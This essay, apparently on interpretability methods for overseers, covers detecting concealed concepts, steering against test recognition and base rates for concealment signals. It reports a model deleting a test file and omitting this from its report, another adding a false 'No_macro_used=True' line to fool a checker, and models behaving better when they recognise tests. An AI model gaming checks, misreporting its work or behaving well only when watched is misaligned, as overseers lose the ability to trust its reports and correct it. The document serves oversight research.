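An overseer could separate the two by comparing the logit of "smile" across the last layers of the Taboo model with the same logit in a model that has learned the word and is allowed to output it. If a component lowers the logit only in the Taboo model, and removing that component makes the model output "smile", the component helps to hide the word.

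### Telling a model not to think of something

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), a study from Anthropic, asked Claude models to copy out a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". A second version of the prompt told them not to think about the word. The researchers measured how closely each model's internal state matched the direction for that word as it wrote the sentence, and compared this with the match for words that weren't in the prompt.

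Every model represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. But even when told not to think about it, most models represented it more strongly than words the prompt didn't mention. In the aquarium example, Claude Opus 4.1 still represented the concept slightly, although the sentence had nothing to do with it.

The researchers' explanation for this is that some attention heads probably gather a little information from every earlier token, so any word in the prompt leaves a trace in what follows. Unmentioned words leave no such trace, so the comparison can't distinguish a failed attempt at suppression from the ordinary effect of reading a word. The gap between the two instructions also doesn't prove that the negative one suppressed anything, since the positive one may have strengthened the concept instead.

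The wording did matter, though. Offering a reward for thinking about the word, or for not thinking about it, worked about as well as a direct instruction. Sentences such as "There is no such thing as aquariums" had a weaker effect or none. The model therefore seems to respond to being instructed or offered a reward, not just to a negative word. The researchers suggest that the instruction changes how strongly attention heads attend to the concept.

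A model that has just read "do not help with weapons" may well have active features for weapons, and so may a model that is writing a refusal, so an overseer who reads activity as endorsement would make serious mistakes. It would also be a mistake to assume that a model will avoid whatever it represents as wrong. *Claude Fable 5*, which reproduces Anthropic's summary of its tests of two models from June 2026, reports that one of them sometimes took reckless actions while its internal state indicated that it knew they were transgressive.

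What an overseer can infer also depends on the layer. In Claude Opus 4.1, the concept returned to the level of the unmentioned words by the final layer, so it had essentially no effect on the output. In all the Claude 3 models, it stayed above that level through the final layer. A monitor that reads the middle layers could detect a concept that never influences what the model writes.

Asking the model what it was thinking may not settle the matter. In another experiment in the same study, the researchers put a random word into Claude Opus 4.1's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. It usually said the word was an accident. When they had also inserted the word's direction into the model's internal state beforehand, it was more likely to say it had meant the word, and it made up a reason.

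### Why models behave well in tests

A model that avoids harmful actions in a test may be well behaved in general, or it may have recognised the test. Laboratories now use steering to investigate this before they release a model. They turn down the features that seem to represent recognition of the test and see whether the model's behaviour gets worse.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report released with the model in 2025, describes the most detailed of these experiments. The main test used 100 honeypots, invented scenarios that seem to let the model do something wrong without getting caught, such as deleting incriminating files while logging is switched off. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took none of these opportunities, but its output mentioned a possible test more than 80% of the time.

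Anthropic chose 14 directions in the model's internal state that seemed related to recognising a test. Ten were sparse features with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content". The other four were differences between the model's states on two prompts, such as one introducing a fictional scenario and one introducing a real one. The researchers then steered against one direction at a time.

| Test | Runs that mentioned a test | Harmful actions before steering | Harmful actions after steering | Harmful actions by the older Claude Sonnet 4 |
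|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% at most | About 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | A few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

In the honeypots, steering against ten random sparse features at the same strength produced no harmful actions, so disturbing the model was not enough to make it misbehave. This is good evidence that the chosen directions matter. A stricter comparison would use features that are active in the same scenarios but unrelated to testing, because a random feature may be irrelevant to the scenario.

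Anthropic concluded that the model's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests, but declined to call this strategic deception. Recognising a test might prompt the model to apply its ethical principles. The steering might also have impaired the model's reasoning, or the chosen directions might have contained some ethical content. In an unsteered earlier version of the model, the activity of the main features only weakly predicted which runs would go wrong.

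The 8–9% figure comes from the most effective of 14 directions, at a strength chosen to make the effects easy to see, so it does not estimate how often the model would misbehave in real use. It isn't an upper limit either, since other features may still have represented the scenario as a test.

A fall in a feature's activity doesn't show that the model is inhibiting it, because a feature also becomes less active when it receives less input. In the same report, two features became less active on the honeypots during training, one for harmful, "mystical" AI characters and one for attempts to manipulate a model with descriptions of misaligned AIs. Anthropic took this to suggest a real improvement, in which the model inhibits its representations of misaligned characters, but reduced input could also explain the fall.

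Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, could not rule out that recognising tests had contributed to Claude Sonnet 4.5's low deception rates. According to a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because it expected the model to recognise the tests even when the model didn't say so.

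In April 2026, Anthropic reported similar experiments on an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Steering that lowered the model's recognition of tests made it somewhat more willing to help users with harmful requests and to follow harmful instructions from a company. The steering had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. No conversation scored above 4 out of 10 for deception, and the steered model misbehaved less than two older models did without steering.

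Anthropic also used an activation verbaliser, a tool that describes the model's internal state in ordinary language, alongside a search for explicit mentions of testing. In simulated conversations, 7.6% of the model's turns showed recognition of a test by at least one of these methods, and most of those turns did not mention the test. The model did not score noticeably better or worse in scenarios where such recognition was common, so unspoken recognition of a test is not sufficient evidence that the test result is misleading.

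What an overseer can infer also depends on the method. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 compared two ways of checking whether the model could tell tests from real coding sessions. One measured its internal state along three directions related to testing and observation, and the other asked the model how likely it was that the conversation was a test. Both methods could identify fully simulated conversations. On tests built from real sessions, the internal measure failed and asking the model worked better, but asking failed on invented tasks in a real coding environment.

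Anthropic points out that the internal measure may respond to something other than testing. But asking the model about testing may lead it to think about testing for the first time. When the internal measure and the model's answer disagree, an overseer can't assume that the internal measure is more accurate.

### How likely is concealment?

Even a reliable signal can be wrong most of the time if concealment is rare. Suppose, as an illustration, that a suppression signal appears in 90% of cases of concealment and 20% of ordinary cases, and that 1% of cases involve concealment. Out of 10,000 cases, we would expect:

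| | Signal | No signal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealment | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Ordinary | 1,980 | 7,920 | 9,900 |
| Total | 2,070 | 7,930 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 2,070 cases with a signal, about 4%, involve concealment. The signal makes concealment more than four times as likely as before, but the ordinary explanations are still far more probable.

Detecting every case of concealment would raise the figure only from 4.3% to 4.8%, while reducing the false alarm rate from 20% to 1% would raise it to 48%. An overseer therefore gains much more from ruling out calibration, instructions, refusals and artefacts as explanations than from catching the last few cases of concealment.

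The overseer's conclusion also depends on other evidence. If the overseer already put the chance of concealment at 20%, perhaps because the model had denied something that its other answers relied on, the original signal would raise it to 53%.

Two of the three numbers are hard to obtain. The third, the false-alarm rate, is easier because one can look for the signal in ordinary use. Anthropic did this with its test for unspoken recognition and found the signal in 7 of about 2,700 turns from internal coding sessions, but warns that the rate could be higher in real situations with more at stake.

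To measure how often the signal accompanies concealment, researchers need known cases of concealment, which they usually create by training models to conceal something. Cywiński and colleagues caution that secrets a model acquires naturally, over a long and complex training process, may be spread more widely through the network and harder to find. The 1% is a guess, because nobody knows how often deployed models conceal things.

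### When there is no signal

In the illustration, which assumes that the method detects 90% of concealment, the absence of a signal lowers the chance of concealment from 1% to 0.13%. If the method detected 30%, the chance would fall only to 0.88%, and the overseer would learn almost nothing.

The Taboo experiments show how much a detection rate can vary with the prompt. With the same models and secrets, the logit lens raised the auditor's success rate by 42 percentage points when the user asked for a hint, but by only 3 when the user asked for the secret. Someone who had tested the method only on hints would greatly overestimate how well it works on refusals. An overseer would probably care more about refusals, because in those cases the model withholds information the user has asked for.

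Different internal methods can also give different results for the same run. Claude Mythos Preview had to make some failing software tests pass without changing the test files. Its solution broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and did not mention this in its report. Anthropic's activation verbaliser described concerns about a grader at about 10% of the tokens, while the sparse features included one for knowingly breaking rules but none for graders. Anthropic thinks its dictionary of features may have been too small to include a grader feature. If the researchers had used only the sparse features, they would have found no sign that the model was thinking about a grader.

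An overseer may also find nothing, because a suppressed feature can be completely inactive, as the "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku were for familiar names. Similarly, a model that refuses by habit may never retrieve what it is refusing to say.

Scale adds to the problem. If a model runs a million times and conceals something in 1% of runs, an overseer who detects 90% of these cases would still miss 1,000.

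### Using a signal as a lead

A signal that is usually wrong can still save a lot of work. In the illustration, someone who investigates cases at random has to check about 100 to find one with concealment. Checking only the cases with a signal reduces this to 23. This misses the 10 cases of concealment that have no signal, so it makes sense to check some random cases as well.

The next test can then be slower and more specific. Suppose the overseer reruns each of the 2,070 cases with the relevant instructions removed and with a harmless reason for the request, and the suppression persists in 80% of the concealment cases and 5% of the ordinary ones. That leaves 72 concealment cases and 99 ordinary ones, so each remaining case has a 42% chance of being concealment.

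This calculation assumes that the two tests make mistakes independently. They won't if both rely on the same internal direction and that direction also responds to, say, fictional stories. A good second test therefore uses a different kind of evidence, such as whether the model relies on the information in another task.

An internal method is most useful when it leads overseers to something they can check without trusting the method. In another run, Claude Mythos Preview had instructions to complete a task without macros, which are small programs inside a document. It used macros anyway and added an unused line to its script, "No_macro_used=True". The activation verbaliser described this as an attempt to mislead an automated checker. Anthropic did not test whether thoughts about a checker caused the model to add the line, but anyone who reads the script can see that it uses macros and that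 the line is false.
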